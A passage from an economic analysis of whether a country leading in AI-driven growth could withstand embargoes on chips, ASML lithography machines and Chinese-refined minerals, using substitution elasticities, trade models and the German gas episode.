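In the last column, the chip share makes no difference. If all new capital must contain chips and the country can't make any, it can't build new capital, and its existing capital shrinks by a tenth each year. This case is deliberately extreme, since the formula leaves out buffers and a real economy could build many things with fewer chips or none.

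Binder tests a related case, in which robot bodies cost ten times as much and replacing a worker takes ten times as much computing. If plants keep their present hours, growth falls from 0.56 to 0.33. That is a drop of about two fifths, although Binder writes in his later article that a tenfold increase in these costs would not significantly affect the growth rate. Growth of 0.33 would still be explosive. But the test doesn't raise the cost of the chips in all the other machines, and it assumes that the country can always get more robots and processors by paying for them.

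Replying to a reader's question on the forum, Binder (djbinder) wrote that he didn't see how chips could be the bottleneck, because they make up a small part of the capital the economy needs and expanding the chip industry could compensate for long lead times. He added that he had not looked into this in detail and might have missed a bottleneck hidden inside a larger sector. His answer is reasonable for a country expanding a complete chip industry, but it doesn't address how a country without some of the necessary tools would get them.

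### Coarse data, fixed methods and full automation

The model could easily miss a bottleneck, because within each sector it treats a dollar of any product as equivalent to a dollar of any other. The capital data are even coarser than the input data. They cover only about 70 industries, so Binder gives each of his 398 industries the average capital needs of the wider industry it belongs to. A chip plant gets the same figure as a plant that assembles simpler electronics, though the chip plant probably needs far more equipment per dollar of output.

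Coarse data can make growth look slower as well as faster. Binder gets a rate of 0.54 for the United States from the 45-industry table and 0.61 from the detailed one, because averaging hides the industries that need little capital. The coarse table therefore understates the rate by only about 11%. For an embargo, the larger risk is that a single missing product could stop a whole sector that looks self-sufficient in the table.

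The model also holds technology fixed at the methods of 2017. Binder considers this cautious, since factories designed for robots could work differently and AI would probably invent better processes. An embargoed country might also redesign products to avoid a missing part. But holding technology fixed assumes that the country already knows how to make everything in the table, and acquiring that knowledge would be the hardest part of replacing some imports. The data describe the chips that American plants made in 2017, and a modern processor from Taiwan may need quite different equipment.

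Full automation is probably the assumption that most economists would dispute. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, raise much the same objection as Clancy, that the slowest tasks would hold back growth. Binder replies that a few remaining human tasks would not matter much at first. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. He expects AI to have taken over the last tasks by then.

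This reply assumes that the rest of the work can be automated and that people can retrain for what remains. The person who shared the interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. Even if Binder is right about labour, his argument doesn't apply to imports. Automation would free millions of workers for the tasks that still needed people, but it would not free any lithography machines for a country that had lost its only supplier.

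## How much output is lost when one imported input disappears

In Binder's growth model, production uses inputs in fixed proportions, so an economy that loses 90% of an essential input loses 90% of the output that depends on it. Standard trade models assume buyers can switch fairly easily between foreign and domestic goods, and predict that the United States would lose only a few per cent of its income without foreign trade. The loss from a chip embargo would fall somewhere between these results, depending on how well producers could manage with fewer chips.

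### From price to damage

An input's share of costs is a good guide to the harm from a small shortage. If chips make up 1% of an economy's costs, losing 1% of them lowers output by about 0.01%, because producers give up the least valuable uses first. As the shortage grows, they have to give up more valuable uses, and the normal price of chips doesn't measure how valuable those are.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily producers can replace one input with others. It is the percentage by which they reduce their use of an input, relative to other inputs, when its relative price rises by 1%. At an elasticity of 0.1, they use only 0.1% less, and at zero they need all inputs in fixed proportions.

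Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, use a production function with a constant elasticity to study natural gas. The same function works for chips. If *q* is the fraction of the normal supply that remains, α is the input's original share of costs, and all other inputs stay the same, output relative to its old level is

$$\frac{Y}{Y_0} = \left[\alpha\, q^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\alpha)\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

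Suppose an embargo removes 90% of an input worth 1% of costs, so *q* is 0.1. At an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent on *q* is −1, and the bracket is 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 = 1.09. Output falls to 1/1.09 of its old level, a loss of 8%. At an elasticity of 0.1, the exponent is −9, the first term in the bracket is 10 million, and the loss is 83%. At an elasticity of exactly 1, the function simplifies to *q* to the power α, and the loss is 2%.

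| Supply lost | Output lost, σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 2.7% | 20% |
| 50% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 18% | 36% | 50% |
| 90% | 2.3% | 8.3% | 83% | 87% | 90% |
| 99% | 4.5% | 50% | 98% | 99% | 99% |

Moll and his co-authors stress the first row, where an elasticity of just 0.05 cuts the output lost in a 20% shortage from 20% to 2.7%. The same elasticity helps much less in a severe shortage. If 90% of the supply is gone, it saves only three percentage points of output. Davidson's threefold loss would correspond to an elasticity of about 0.2 in the 90% row.

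If Taiwan still makes close to 92% of leading-edge logic chips, the loss of its fabs belongs in the 90% row, where the output loss ranges from 2% to almost 90% depending on the elasticity of substitution, which nobody has measured for such a large cut. Chips' share of costs also matters, unless the elasticity is zero. Moll and colleagues mention Taiwan when they point out that doubling this share from 1% to 2% would raise the output loss in a 20% shortage from 2.7% to 4.5%. An AI-driven economy might spend a far larger share on chips. At a share of 10%, a 90% cut with an elasticity of 0.5 would reduce output by 47%, compared with 8% at a share of 1%.

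The table is also too kind to a growing economy, because it compares the remaining supply with what the economy needed before. Suppose the country's own plants go on making as many chips as ever, but it can't get any additional ones, while all its other inputs keep growing. If the elasticity is below 1, output approaches a ceiling. Relative to its starting level, the ceiling is

$$\alpha^{-\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

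With chips at 1% of costs, output could eventually grow a hundredfold if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, but only 3.2-fold if it is 0.2 and 1.7-fold if it is 0.1. An economy that had been doubling every year would run into the 1.7-fold limit almost at once, so its explosive growth could end even if its output never fell.

### What trade models predict for autarky

Trade economists have a short formula for the cost of autarky. Arkolakis, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2012), in *New Trade Models, Same Old Gains?*, show that across a wide class of models, the share of real income a country would lose depends on only two numbers:

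$$\text{loss} = 1-\lambda^{1/\varepsilon}$$

Here λ is the share of a country's spending that goes to domestic goods. The trade elasticity ε, written as a positive number, is the percentage by which imports fall relative to domestic goods when trade costs rise by 1%. Imports made up 7% of American spending in 2000, so λ was 0.93. With the usual estimates of ε, between 5 and 10, the loss is between 0.7% and 1.4%.

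Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2013), in *Trade Theory with Numbers*, apply this formula and several more elaborate versions to data for 2008:

| Version of the model | Loss for the United States | Loss for China |
|---|---|---|
| One sector | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Many sectors, no trade in inputs | 4.4% | 4.0% |
| Many sectors, with trade in inputs | 8.3% | 11.5% |
| The same, with firms of varying productivity and gains from product variety | 10.3% | 77.9% |

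Trade in inputs raises the loss because more expensive imports raise the prices of domestic goods, including those that other domestic producers use. The 77.9% figure for China deserves little weight because Russia gains 7.1% from autarky in the same version of the model, and the results are very sensitive to the assumed value of product variety.

If the third row were right, an embargo would hardly matter to a leader. An economy growing at 30% a year would take four months to make up a one-off output loss of 8.3%, provided its growth rate stayed the same.

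But these models suit a slow retreat from trade in ordinary goods much better than a sudden loss of specialised ones. In the simplest version, a trade elasticity of 5 means an elasticity of substitution of 6 between goods from different countries. Whenever the elasticity of substitution is above 1, no import is indispensable in the model, so a country could lose every foreign chip and replace them with more of its own products. Economists usually estimate the trade elasticity by comparing how much countries trade at different levels of trade costs, so it reflects arrangements that firms have had years to make. It is also an average over many suppliers, most of which, unlike ASML, have competitors.

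Adding more sectors to the model helps only up to a point. The multi-sector versions use 35 sectors and assume an elasticity of 1 between them. They would give a total loss if a country could produce none of one sector's goods, but they give a modest loss if it makes some goods in every sector. As in Binder's tables, EUV machines are grouped into a broader category, so losing them isn't modeled separately. Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare also leave open whether one can ignore short-run frictions or the long-run effect of trade on growth.

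### How a shortage spreads

A missing input harms even industries that don't use it directly. In the German debate over Russian gas, pessimists feared that less gas would mean less glass, then fewer bottles, less medicine and worse hospital care. If nobody along this chain could substitute anything, a 20% shortage of gas would become a 20% shortage at every stage. The shortage would stop spreading at any stage where a substitute was available, for example if drug companies could import bottles or hospitals could use medicine in plastic packaging.

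*Networks, Barriers, and Trade* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) models supply chains across countries and finds that the gains from trade are significantly larger when the model includes realistic complementarities, meaning inputs that producers need together and can't easily substitute. The losses from autarky would therefore be larger than simpler formulas suggest. According to a LessWrong discussion, *the economy is a graph not a pipeline*, just about everything is within three supply-chain steps of steel, concrete or copper wire. Large countries make those materials themselves, but chips are now nearly as widely needed.

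A rule of thumb from this kind of model avoids having to trace every link. Let *m* be the quantity of the import and *s* its share of national spending *E*. Then

$$\Delta \log E \approx s\,\Delta \log m + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta s\,\Delta \log m$$

The second term measures the difficulty of substitution. When buyers can't do without a good, they bid up its price, and its share of spending rises sharply. For a 30% cut in German gas imports, with gas rising from 1.2% to 4.8% of spending, the formula gives a loss of about 1%. It is also a useful check on forecasts of much larger losses, which would require an enormous rise in spending on gas. The formula is an approximation that becomes less accurate as the cut deepens. In the earlier example with a 90% cut and an elasticity of 0.1, it gives a loss of 69% instead of 83%.

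### Germany without Russian gas

In March 2022, two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, the economist Rüdiger Bachmann and his co-authors forecast that losing all Russian gas would reduce Germany's output by 1% to 3% in the first year. Germany was getting about 55% of its gas from Russia. Studies funded by trade unions and business associations put the loss at 6% to 12%. The head of the chemical company BASF asked whether Germans wanted to destroy their whole economy, and Chancellor Olaf Scholz called it irresponsible to rely on such mathematical models.

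Russia cut deliveries sharply in June and stopped the main pipeline at the end of August. German output still grew by nearly 2% over the year, though it fell by 0.4% in the last quarter and then stagnated. These figures don't show how Germany would have done with Russian gas, so they can't confirm a loss of exactly 1% or 3%. A loss of 12% is not credible, because it would mean that output would have grown by about 12% with Russian gas. Moll and colleagues are defending their own side's forecast, but Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, agrees that events supported it.

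This is good evidence against assuming that an industry's warnings apply to the whole economy, but much weaker evidence about an embargo, because Germany replaced most of the lost gas with other imports. From July 2022 to March 2023, it lost Russian supplies worth 41% of its previous gas consumption, and extra imports from countries such as Norway and the United States replaced 33 of those 41 percentage points. Gas use fell by about 20%, partly because Germany was also filling its storage. A reduction of that size is in the mild first row of the table above.

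If the other suppliers had also stopped selling to Germany, and German consumption had fallen by the full 41%, the same production function would give an output loss of 25% at an elasticity of 0.05, compared with 2.7% for the 20% reduction. At an elasticity of 0.1, the loss from the 41% reduction would be 8%. Both elasticities are illustrative, but the comparison suggests that the suppliers that kept selling spared Germany a much larger loss.

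Trade also helped stop the shortage from spreading. Output in energy-intensive industries fell by almost 20%, while the rest of industry, which makes up more than four fifths of industrial production, declined only slightly. This was partly because German companies could import gas-intensive goods such as ammonia instead of making them. A leader facing a chip embargo could not count on importing finished servers or robots instead, because a coalition that refused to sell chips would presumably refuse to sell those too.

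Germany's economy was also less exposed than its industrial reputation suggests, because manufacturing accounts for only about a quarter of its value added. Binder's fastest-growing economy would have much larger machinery and metals industries and a smaller share of output from unaffected services, so its total output would fall more.

Hassan adds that the forecasts assumed prices could rise and people would respond to them, a condition that a government under embargo might easily break. If it froze the price of chips or allocated them by political influence, the country could lose more output than the production function implies.

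### The first months and the later years

Substitution gets easier with time. A glassmaker probably can't switch a furnace from gas to fuel oil overnight, but some German glassmakers did so when they had more time. An elasticity is therefore meaningful only for a given period. If it were 0.1 in the first months after a 90% cut in the chip supply and 0.5 some years later, the output loss would shrink from 83% to 8%, even with no increase in the chip supply.

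Losing one input can halt production at first, as carmakers have found. In 2021 they stopped assembly lines around the world because they couldn't get enough chips, many of which cost only a few dollars. Some left out features such as heated seats to stretch their supply, but a car can't run without its engine controller. In October 2025, China blocked exports from the Chinese plants of Nexperia, a Dutch-based maker of simple chips, after the Dutch government took control of the company. Within weeks, Honda was cutting production in North America. A shortage of rare-earth magnets earlier that year had also disrupted car production.

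In these cases the elasticity was close to zero inside the car plant, but it can be higher for the whole economy because buyers can keep their old cars or take the train, and workers and materials can move to industries that need fewer chips. Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1955 that even if no firm can substitute one input for another, the economy they make up can have an elasticity of 1. Industry leaders may therefore overestimate the national damage even when they describe their own factories correctly.

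For a leader, this kind of adjustment protects output better than it protects growth. An economy short of processors could build more houses and fewer data centres, and its measured output might hold up well, but the houses wouldn't add to its supply of digital workers. Explosive growth depends on the elasticity within the industries that make chips, robots and power plants, where a missing part is harder to work around.

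A stockpile is most valuable at the start of a cut-off, when substitution is hardest. Germany kept importing and storing gas over the summer before Russia's final cut-off. Moll and colleagues calculate that Germany could have managed even if Russian supplies had ended in March, finishing the next winter with its storage about 25% full instead of 65%. Their calculation assumes that gas consumption and imports from other suppliers would have been the same, so it supports the case for an earlier break with Russia but doesn't show that a country could survive losing all its suppliers.

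### Would an automated economy adapt faster?

A fully automated economy might shorten the early months when companies can't easily replace a missing input. Engineers are scarce today, and a carmaker that loses one chip may need many of them to redesign a circuit and test the new version. With millions of digital engineers, companies could redesign thousands of products at once. Robots could also move between industries without the retraining human workers need. If AI raised the elasticity of substitution from 0.1 to 0.5 within months, a severe shortage would reduce output far less.

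Physical work would still take time. The glass furnace needs new burners, a replacement part must be tested in heat and cold, and a data centre designed for one kind of processor may need different cooling for another. More importantly, some inputs may have no good substitute, however many engineers look for one.

Automation would also make chips much more important to the economy. Today a company short of computing power can hire people instead. In an automated economy, the workers themselves would run on chips, and there would be far too few people to fill the gap. The growth model that Erdil and Besiroglu use sets the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 1, which is high by the standards of this section. Even so, if an embargo left a country with a tenth of the human and digital workers it would otherwise have had, its output would be 80% lower.

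## Foreign lithography machines and leading-edge chip plants

No country makes an advanced AI processor alone, and lithography machines would probably be the hardest part of the supply chain to replace. ASML, which makes the best ones, depends on parts from Germany, the United States and elsewhere. Its 2025 sales of €32.7 billion were only about 0.03% of world output, but nobody can expand production of the most advanced chips without its machines.

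### From design to finished module

To make an AI processor, engineers first use design software to lay out its billions of transistors and wires. Kwang and Lee report in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* that American companies earned 46% of the world's chip-design revenue in 2021, more than double their nearest competitor's share.

A mask maker then writes each layer of the layout onto a mask, a plate that works like a photographic negative. Other companies purify silicon, grow it into a cylinder and slice it into wafers.

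The fab builds the chip on a wafer, one layer at a time. For each layer, it deposits a film of material, coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist, and prints the pattern with light. It then develops the photoresist and etches away the material that is no longer covered. Making the chip takes hundreds of steps and up to six months, according to the *Strategic report* in ASML's annual report for 2025. A packaging plant then joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory from other fabs to form a module that is ready to go into a server.

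The table lists the main suppliers and what would be left if the supply chain split between the United States and its allies (the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan). The market shares come from Akimitsu, except those for immersion DUV, which are 2024 figures from AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. The last two columns are rough judgements.

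| Step | Main suppliers | Left to the United States alone | Left to the allies alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys and Cadence (US), Siemens EDA (German-owned, based in the US): 74% together | Nearly all | Little |
| EUV machines | ASML (Netherlands): 100% | No new machines | No new machines without American light sources |
| Immersion DUV machines | ASML: 98.7%; Nikon (Japan): 1.3% | No new machines | Most, with Japanese light sources |
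| Etching and deposition tools | Applied Materials and Lam Research (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Most | Some |
| Mask blanks and photoresists | Hoya, AGC, JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and Shin-Etsu (Japan) | A small part | Nearly all |
| Silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu and Sumco (Japan), GlobalWafers (Taiwan), Siltronic (Germany), SK Siltron (South Korea) | A small part | Nearly all |
| Leading-edge fabs | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea), Intel (US) | Intel's American plants and foreign-owned ones in the US | Most |
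| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US): 100% together | A small part | Nearly all |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC: about 90% | A small part | Nearly all |

As with Nvidia, a supplier's chips are not always made in its home country. Micron, an American company, makes much of its memory in Asia, and Taiwan's TSMC has a plant in Arizona.

### How the machines print a pattern

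The smallest feature a lithography machine can print in one exposure depends on its light and its optics:

$$CD = k_1\,\frac{\lambda}{NA}$$

*CD*, the critical dimension, is the size of that feature, and λ is the wavelength of the light. *NA*, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. The factor *k*₁ depends on the rest of the process, and engineers struggle to get it much below 0.3.

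Immersion DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nm. A thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer raises the numerical aperture to about 1.35. With *k*₁ at 0.3, the smallest feature they can print is 43 nm. EUV machines use 13.5 nm light. Most have a numerical aperture of 0.33 and can print 12 nm features at the same *k*₁, and the newest have an aperture of 0.55 and can print 7 nm features.

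Node names are now just labels, and the narrowest lines on a 7 nm chip are about 20 nm wide. An immersion machine can still produce them by printing some of a layer's lines first and the rest in the gaps between them. Each extra exposure takes more machine time and processing, and creates another chance of misalignment, so the fab gets fewer working chips from the same equipment.

EUV machines avoid most of these repeated exposures, but their light is very hard to make. As van Gerven (2026) explains in *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept*, a carbon dioxide laser fires at microscopic drops of tin in a vacuum chamber, turning them into plasma, a hot gas of charged particles that gives off EUV light. The laser hits each drop twice, first to flatten it and then to vaporise it. The latest sources repeat this 60,000 times a second, according to ASML's *Our business strategy*. Very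 little of the laser's energy becomes useful light. According to heise online's *EUV Lithography*, the lasers already reach 40 kilowatts, while ASML hopes to have a 1,000-watt light source ready for mass production by 2030.

Almost all materials absorb EUV light, including air and glass. The light therefore has to travel through a vacuum, and the machine has to focus it with mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror has more than 100 thin layers, whose faint reflections add up to a strong one. Even so, a mirror reflects only about 70% of the light. After ten mirrors, less than 3% would be left, which is why the source has to be so powerful.

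The mask is also a mirror. It reflects the pattern of one layer, and further mirrors shrink the image and project it onto the photoresist. A platform called the wafer stage moves the wafer under the light. The stage has to quickly line up each new layer with the ones below it to within a few nanometres. ASML's NXE:3800E processes 220 wafers an hour, or one every 16 seconds.

Even with EUV available, older DUV machines still print most of the layers in chips, according to ASML. An embargo on immersion DUV machines alone could therefore stop a country from building new leading-edge fabs, even if it had plenty of EUV machines.

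### Why the machines are hard to copy

An EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, according to AI Futures Project. A country that copied 99.9% of them correctly would still have 100 faulty ones to find and fix.

ASML buys about 80% of its materials and parts, by value, from other companies. Of its roughly 5,100 suppliers, only about 900 supply anything that goes into its products. The total is often cited as evidence of how complex the machines are, but the other 4,200 suppliers provide goods and services that any large company needs. Replacing the 900 would still be an enormous task, particularly since many depend on specialised suppliers of their own.

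Some of the 900 suppliers have no substitute. Carl Zeiss SMT, a German company, is ASML's only supplier of lenses and mirrors, and its capacity limits how many machines ASML can build. ASML expects that it would effectively have to stop doing business if Zeiss stopped production for a long time. Another German company, Trumpf, makes the lasers for the EUV light source. Germany could therefore stop EUV machine production even if the Dutch government wanted it to continue.

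ASML owns 24.9% of its supplier Zeiss SMT, and its contracts forbid core suppliers from selling EUV components to other companies, according to AI Futures Project. Even without an embargo, these contracts would be an obstacle to outbidding ASML for its suppliers' parts, which Kokotajlo suggests a company with superintelligent AI could do.

Zeiss's limited capacity would be a problem for explosive growth even under free trade. Setting aside productivity gains, an economy that doubled every year would also need to double its stock of lithography machines every year, and ASML couldn't deliver that many unless hundreds of suppliers expanded just as fast. A leading country would therefore need to help expand this supply chain even if it could trade freely, and under an embargo it would have to build its own.

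### How long ASML took

ASML spent decades turning EUV light into a useful product. The dates in the table come from AI Futures Project, and the figure for the power of the first prototype's light source comes from ASML.

| Year | Step in EUV development |
|---|---|
| 1980s | Scientists do the basic research |
| 1997 | A consortium called EUV LLC begins commercial development |
| 1999 | ASML joins the consortium |
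| 2006–2008 | ASML ships demonstration machines |
| 2010 | ASML releases its first full prototype, with a one-watt light source |
| 2013 | ASML buys Cymer, which makes its light sources |
| 2017 | ASML ships its first machine for high-volume production |
| 2019 | Samsung and TSMC use EUV to make 7 nm chips commercially |
| 2020 | TSMC uses EUV to make 5 nm chips commercially |

Immersion DUV took less time, partly because it built on existing machines. ASML shipped its first immersion machine in 2004, and TSMC began commercial production of 7 nm chips with the technology in 2018.

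After a cut-off, a leading country that builds a machine able to produce EUV light, or even a few working chips, may still be years from making chips by the million. Ten years passed between the first full EUV prototype and 5 nm production. ASML had to make the light source much more powerful and the whole machine reliable enough to run day and night.

Under the delay test, a leader with 60% of world output that stalled for ten years would keep its majority only if the rest of the world took more than 17 years to double its output. If the leader stalled for 23 years, the full span from 1997 to 2020, that doubling would have to take more than 39 years. At 3% growth, output doubles in about 23 years, so the leader would keep its majority after the shorter stall but lose it after the longer one. If the coalition had advanced AI of its own, even a ten-year stall would probably be too long.

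ASML's history is a weak guide to how long a second attempt at EUV lithography would take. ASML tried to make EUV light with xenon before it settled on tin, and a latecomer could skip that mistake and many others. But ASML had advantages that an embargoed country might lack. Its suppliers Zeiss and Trumpf were already among the best in their fields, and Intel, Samsung and TSMC invested in ASML and helped it improve the machines. Even Canon and Nikon, two experienced lithography companies, never brought an EUV machine to market.

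### If the chain split

ASML has depended on the United States since it bought Cymer, a light-source maker in San Diego. According to ASML's *San Diego at a glance*, the site develops and makes light sources for both DUV and EUV machines. ASML also has a factory in Wilton, Connecticut. If the United States were in the lead and the Netherlands joined an embargo against it, the American government could stop these factories from exporting. ASML could then not finish new EUV machines once its stock of light sources ran out.

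The United States couldn't finish any EUV machines either. It would have the light-source factory, but not the German mirrors or the German laser that the light source needs. Two American start-ups are working on alternatives. xLight wants to produce EUV light with a particle accelerator, but it plans to feed that light into ASML's machines. Substrate is trying to build a complete system that uses X-rays, an approach AI Futures Project considers more speculative.

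The allies would be in a stronger position in immersion DUV. Nikon makes complete machines in Japan, and another Japanese company, Gigaphoton, makes DUV light sources. No American company makes immersion machines.

Elsewhere in the supply chain, the allies would need to replace American design software and chipmaking machines. Fabs in Taiwan and South Korea use etching and deposition machines from Applied Materials and Lam Research and inspection machines from KLA, all American companies. Tokyo Electron could supply substitutes for some of these machines, but probably not for all of them soon. The allies might keep using design software they had already installed, but without updates or technical support it would become less useful with each new generation of chips.

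The United States would keep the leading-edge fabs on its own soil. The World Economic Forum's *The myth of AI sovereignty* predicts that TSMC's Arizona plants will be a generation behind those in Taiwan even when all of them are running. The article is an opinion piece against national self-sufficiency, and its claim that a country can move factories but not learning curves is too strong, since engineers do learn new processes. Being one generation behind would not by itself end explosive growth. In the simplified model of chip costs, with chips at 5% of new capital, growth stayed explosive until chips cost about 16 times as much. A shortage of machines for new fabs would be much worse than having slightly older chips.

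After this kind of split, neither side could add EUV machines until it had replaced what the other used to supply. Their shares of world output would depend partly on which side did this first. The allies would probably have the easier task in lithography. They would need a new light source, which is one of the hardest components, but would keep ASML's main factories and engineers and the suppliers of the optics and lasers. They would probably also have most of the newest machines already in use, since customers in Taiwan and South Korea accounted for half of ASML's sales in 2025. The United States would need to replace almost everything except the light source, though a large enough lead in AI could make up for the extra work.

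If China were in the lead and faced the United States and its allies, the coalition would keep the whole lithography supply chain. China has never received an EUV machine from ASML, because the Dutch government blocked a planned sale in 2019 under American pressure. It imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, and its fabs can use the immersion models to make 7 nm chips with repeated exposures. To expand further under an embargo, China would need domestically made machines, which are still at an early stage of development.

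An embargo would also cost the coalition revenue. Chinese customers provided 29.1% of ASML's sales in 2025, or about €9.5 billion, which is twice what the company spent on research and development. ASML's machines also contain rare-earth magnets, which China could restrict. ASML began preparing for such restrictions in early 2024 and reports no material effect on its customers so far, but it has not yet faced a complete and lasting cut-off.

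### What would stop a fab first

Without stockpiles, a fab would stop first for lack of materials. It needs a constant supply of new wafers, and processing them uses up photoresist, gases and other chemicals. Running out of any one of these can halt production. Photoresist is a particular concern because its main suppliers are all Japanese and it deteriorates in storage. A country that built its own EUV machines would still depend on Japan if it couldn't make the photoresist for them.

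A lack of service and spare parts would take longer to have an effect, because machines break down at different times. ASML has about 10,000 customer support employees, who work around the clock. It also reuses 90% of the parts that come back from customers and its own factories, so an embargo would stop fabs from sending broken parts out as well as from getting repaired ones back. Some EUV parts wear out in normal use. For example, tin from the light source gradually dirties the collector, the mirror that gathers the light, and Zeiss supplies the replacements. A fab without spares would lose its EUV machines one after another, but might keep some running with parts from the others.

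A fab can lose knowledge quickly if the people who have it must leave. American rules already limit the support that US citizens and residents can give to advanced fabs in China, even for equipment made elsewhere. ASML says that engineers with the right skills are scarce and rarely found in other industries. But 52% of its employees have been there for less than five years, so it must be able to train newcomers when experienced colleagues are there to teach them. A fab under embargo would still have its own engineers, who know its everyday processes. It would need the outside experts most when a machine developed an unfamiliar fault or when the fab tried to move to a new node.

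Having the same machines does not guarantee the same results. In *The Silicon Leash*, the blogger dnhkng points out that Samsung uses the same ASML machines as TSMC but gets fewer working chips from each wafer, and he attributes the difference to unwritten experience. From this and the time it takes to build fabs and their suppliers, he concludes that even superintelligent AI would depend on the human-run chip industry for 10 to 20 years. The gap between TSMC and Samsung is good evidence that experience matters, but weak evidence of how fast AI could gain that experience by running its own fabs, and the figure of 10 to 20 years is a guess.

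A ban on new machines would do the least immediate harm to existing production. About 95% of the systems ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use, including nearly all of its PAS 5500 machines, which date from the early 1990s. But these figures mostly describe older, simpler equipment that has needed ASML's support. To keep the PAS 5500 running until at least 2035, the company has had to redesign obsolete electronics and recover knowledge that was disappearing as engineers retired.

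A ban on new lithography machines would limit growth in chip production almost at once. Upgrading installed machines could help a little. ASML's NXE:3800E processes 37% more wafers an hour than the model before it. If demand for chips doubled every year, a gain of that size across all installed machines would cover less than six months of growth. The country would also need ASML to supply the upgrades.

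## China's export controls on gallium, germanium, graphite and rare earths

China refines most of the world's supply of several minerals used in chips, motors and batteries. Since 2023 it has required export licences for gallium, germanium, graphite and some rare earths, and for eleven months it banned sales of gallium and germanium to the United States. The effects are some of the best recent evidence of what happens when a dominant supplier stops selling.

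### What the minerals do

Gallium arsenide and gallium nitride handle high frequencies or high voltages better than silicon, and some gallium compounds emit light. AI processors are silicon chips, but data centres use gallium-based lasers to send data between servers. Chips account for 73% of American gallium consumption, according to *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026), a yearly mineral summary from the US Geological Survey (USGS).

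The main American use of germanium is in fibre-optic cable, where it helps keep the light inside the glass. *Germanium* (Tolcin, 2026), another USGS summary, also lists infrared lenses, solar cells for satellites and radiation detectors. Graphite forms the negative electrode, or anode, of most lithium-ion batteries, including those in cars, robots and grid storage.

The rare earths are 17 metals with similar chemistry. Neodymium and praseodymium make the strongest permanent magnets, and small additions of dysprosium or terbium keep the magnets working when they get hot. Magnets account for about 95% of rare earth consumption by value, according to *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront* by the International Energy Agency (IEA). Most compact, powerful motors use these magnets, and a robot needs a motor at nearly every joint.

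The graphite mining share below comes from *Graphite (Natural)* (Stewart, 2026). The refining shares are IEA figures for 2025, as reported in *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026) by BOFIT, a research institute of the Bank of Finland. The rare earth mining and magnet shares are for 2024.

| Material | China's share of mining or primary production | China's share of later stages |
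|---|---|---|
| Gallium | 99% | No comparable figure |
| Germanium | No reliable figure | Largest producer of the metal, share unpublished |
| Natural graphite | About 80% | 94% of battery-grade graphite |
| Magnet rare earths | About 60% | 84% of refining, 94% of finished magnets |

### Why refining is the chokepoint

Alumina refineries recover gallium as a by-product from bauxite, the ore of aluminium, which contains about 50 parts per million on average. The world's bauxite holds more than a million tonnes of gallium, over a thousand times the 900 tonnes that producers recovered in 2025. Countries other than China have the ore but lack working recovery equipment. Kazakhstan, Hungary and Germany stopped production between 2013 and 2016. Schnebele estimates that idle plants outside China could still make about 100 tonnes a year, five times what the United States uses, though some of them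 have not run for a decade.

A mine in Alaska produces zinc concentrates that contain germanium, but the mine's operator sends some of them to Canada because no American plant refines germanium from ore. Graphite also needs processing. Producers have to purify the natural flakes and shape them into tiny spheres before a battery maker can use them. China has only 29% of known graphite reserves, according to IISD's *Natural Graphite* (2026), but 94% of battery-grade production.

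Rare earths are the hardest to refine because they behave almost identically in chemical reactions. Refineries send them through long rows of tanks that each separate them only slightly. Other plants then turn the separated oxides into metals, alloys and finally magnets. Johnston (2026) estimates in *Rare Earths* that the United States mined 42,500 tonnes in 2022 but made only 95 tonnes of rare earth compounds and metals. It exported about as much as it mined.

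Private companies have had little reason to build the missing plants because the market is so small. American imports of gallium metal cost about $15 million in 2025. A government could easily afford a plant, though, if it were willing to accept the loss.

### From licences to a ban

In August 2023 China began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium to any country. In December it extended the requirement to natural flake graphite and high-grade synthetic graphite.

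The ban on sales to the United States came a year later, one day after Washington announced new controls on chips and chipmaking equipment for China. The Chinese commerce ministry's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024) prohibits exports of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to American military users or for military purposes. It also bars sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard materials to any American buyer "in principle", and requires stricter checks on graphite. People and companies in other countries are legally liable under the notice if they pass Chinese supplies on to Americans. According to Thomson Reuters' *China export ban of critical minerals to the US*, China had not used such a broad ban on re-exports before.

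In April 2025, after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring licences to export samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. The rule applies to all destinations and also covers magnets that contain these elements. Pillsbury's *China suspends export controls* explains that electronic components and products made with the magnets are exempt. A foreign company that couldn't get the magnets might therefore still be able to buy finished Chinese products that contain them.

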